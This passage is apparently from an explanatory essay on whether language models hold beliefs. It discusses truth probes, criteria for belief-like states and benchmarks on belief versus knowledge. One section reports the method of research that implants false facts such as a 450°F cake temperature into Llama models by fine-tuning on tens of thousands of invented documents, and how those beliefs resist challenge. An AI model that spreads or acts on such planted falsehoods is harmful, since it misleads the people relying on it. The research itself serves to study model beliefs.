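is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. We can picture w as a direction in the space of possible vectors, with the probe measuring how far x lies along it. The probe never sees the sentence, so it can use only what the vector contains. Researchers then test it on new sentences.

Probes of networks' internal states have found the positions of Othello pieces and grammatical features such as plural number. But a successful truth probe shows only that a network's states carry information about truth. The network may be unable to use that information, like the robot at the keypad.

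Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for calling a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state be mostly true on subjects where they expect the model to be right. Researchers use this requirement to identify the state in the first place, and it still allows the model to have false beliefs. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language might start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, and once she understands them, she can discover that they are wrong about other subjects, such as monetary policy.

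A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50% if half the sentences were true. The probes were evidently detecting something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences, perhaps whether the words belong together. Other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, are harder to separate from truth, so the disjunction problem arises for probes as it did for the door sensor.

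Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not be confident that it is both even and odd. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train probes without labels for which sentences were true. These probes also failed to cope with negation. Herrmann and Levinstein explain this failure by arguing that too many things are coherent, since whatever is true in some other possible world is as consistent as the truth.

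Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding beliefs work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They also call the condition pragmatic, because a network might track truth differently in each field and just be hard to read. A failure of uniformity therefore seems to count less against models having beliefs than against our being able to find out what those beliefs are.

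The use condition, which the robot at the keypad fails, requires the model to use the state as one uses a belief when it works out what to write. To test this, Marks and Tegmark altered vectors along the candidate direction and checked whether the model became worse at judging statements true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. Researchers push the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, that state was guiding its advice. As of 2024, nobody had comprehensive tests of this kind, and Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether any state in a language model meets all four conditions.

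### Implanting a false fact

If a language model can have beliefs, researchers should be able to give it a false one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false facts, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released in late 2024, and they compared three methods:

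1. They told the model the false fact in its prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another language model had written to be as convincing as possible.
2. They edited the network directly, changing how it associates a subject such as cakes with a property such as a temperature.
3. They trained it further on 40,000 invented documents that took the false fact for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

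To see how far a false fact had spread, researchers gave the model tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the false fact, except when it was wildly implausible, but direct editing worked poorly.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether prompted and trained models would keep a false fact when challenged. In one test, they told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued back. Letting the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens barely changed its answers about six false facts. In one case,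 it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

This comes close to a false belief in the ordinary sense, since the state guides the model's work on ovens as well as its answers about cakes. It also fits the account of grounding through testimony. The model's state can be about cakes because of how people use the word, and false because the invented documents describe cakes incorrectly. But the model seems to treat testimony differently from how a careful reader would. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, fictional ones or none, the model's belief in the false facts hardly changed. So although the documents caused the belief, it is doubtful that the model treated them as reasons for it.

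A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, although those models often abandoned the falsehoods when challenged. So when a probe classifies a statement as true, that doesn't establish that the model has a lasting belief in it. The model may be assuming it only for the current conversation.

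For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false, and tested them on the remaining one. The table shows whether the probes could detect facts implanted with documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probes detect it? |
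|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally yes |

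The invented documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe might pick up traces of this difference, so its success does not prove that the model disbelieves what the documents say. The gravity example is better evidence of a shallow belief. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We might say that the model believes the law only in some contexts, or that it has no settled belief about gravity.

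*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of training by training a model on documents that assume the truth of whatever a marked part of the prompt states. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model still gave up the resulting beliefs when someone pushed back over several turns. Separate models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, kept their beliefs more reliably.

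### Simulating a believer

The deflationary view is that none of these models believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is "sequence prediction". One can extend this to claim that a chatbot only simulates a believer, since it continues a script in which a helpful assistant answers questions and, with another prompt, would continue one in which somebody insists that the earth is flat.

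Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the view confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Predicting text might likewise require a network to track the truth. This applies even when the model plays a liar, because it will write better lies if it can tell what is true. The argument leaves open whether any particular model tracks the truth, but it shows that "it only predicts the next token" is no reason to deny it.

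For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence when asked ordinary questions, but did badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on documents usually passed both tests, so these tests can distinguish a pretending model from one that has something more like a belief.

If a role guides the model's work across many tasks and survives instructions to abandon it, it does most of what we expect a belief to do. A deflationist who thinks the training merely gave the model a role it can't easily drop would need to say what this role lacks to be a belief. The answer might be consciousness, which these experiments do not measure.

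### Telling belief from knowledge

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. Suppose a user writes that he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks whether he believes this. The correct answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. On false beliefs, the models were right 54.4% of the time when the user was speaking about himself and 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else.

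The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

These questions test whether a model can reason about beliefs, which is different from whether it has any. A simple program with no beliefs about Australia could pass this part of the test by answering "yes" whenever a question repeats a belief that the user has just stated. A chicken can perhaps believe that the farmer will feed it without being able to reason about beliefs. A wrong answer may even be a sign of belief, because if a model replies "No, the capital is Canberra", its own verdict on the capital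 has affected its answer, roughly as the condition of use requires.

The gap between 54.4% and 80.7% is more likely to come from training that taught chatbots to correct their users than from simply lacking the concept of belief, since the models needed that concept in both cases. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) investigates this by varying the questions across 18 verbs for believing and comparing instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking.

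The results matter more if Davidson is right that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. In that case, the scores for other people's beliefs are probably the better evidence, because a habit of correcting the user is less likely to distort them.
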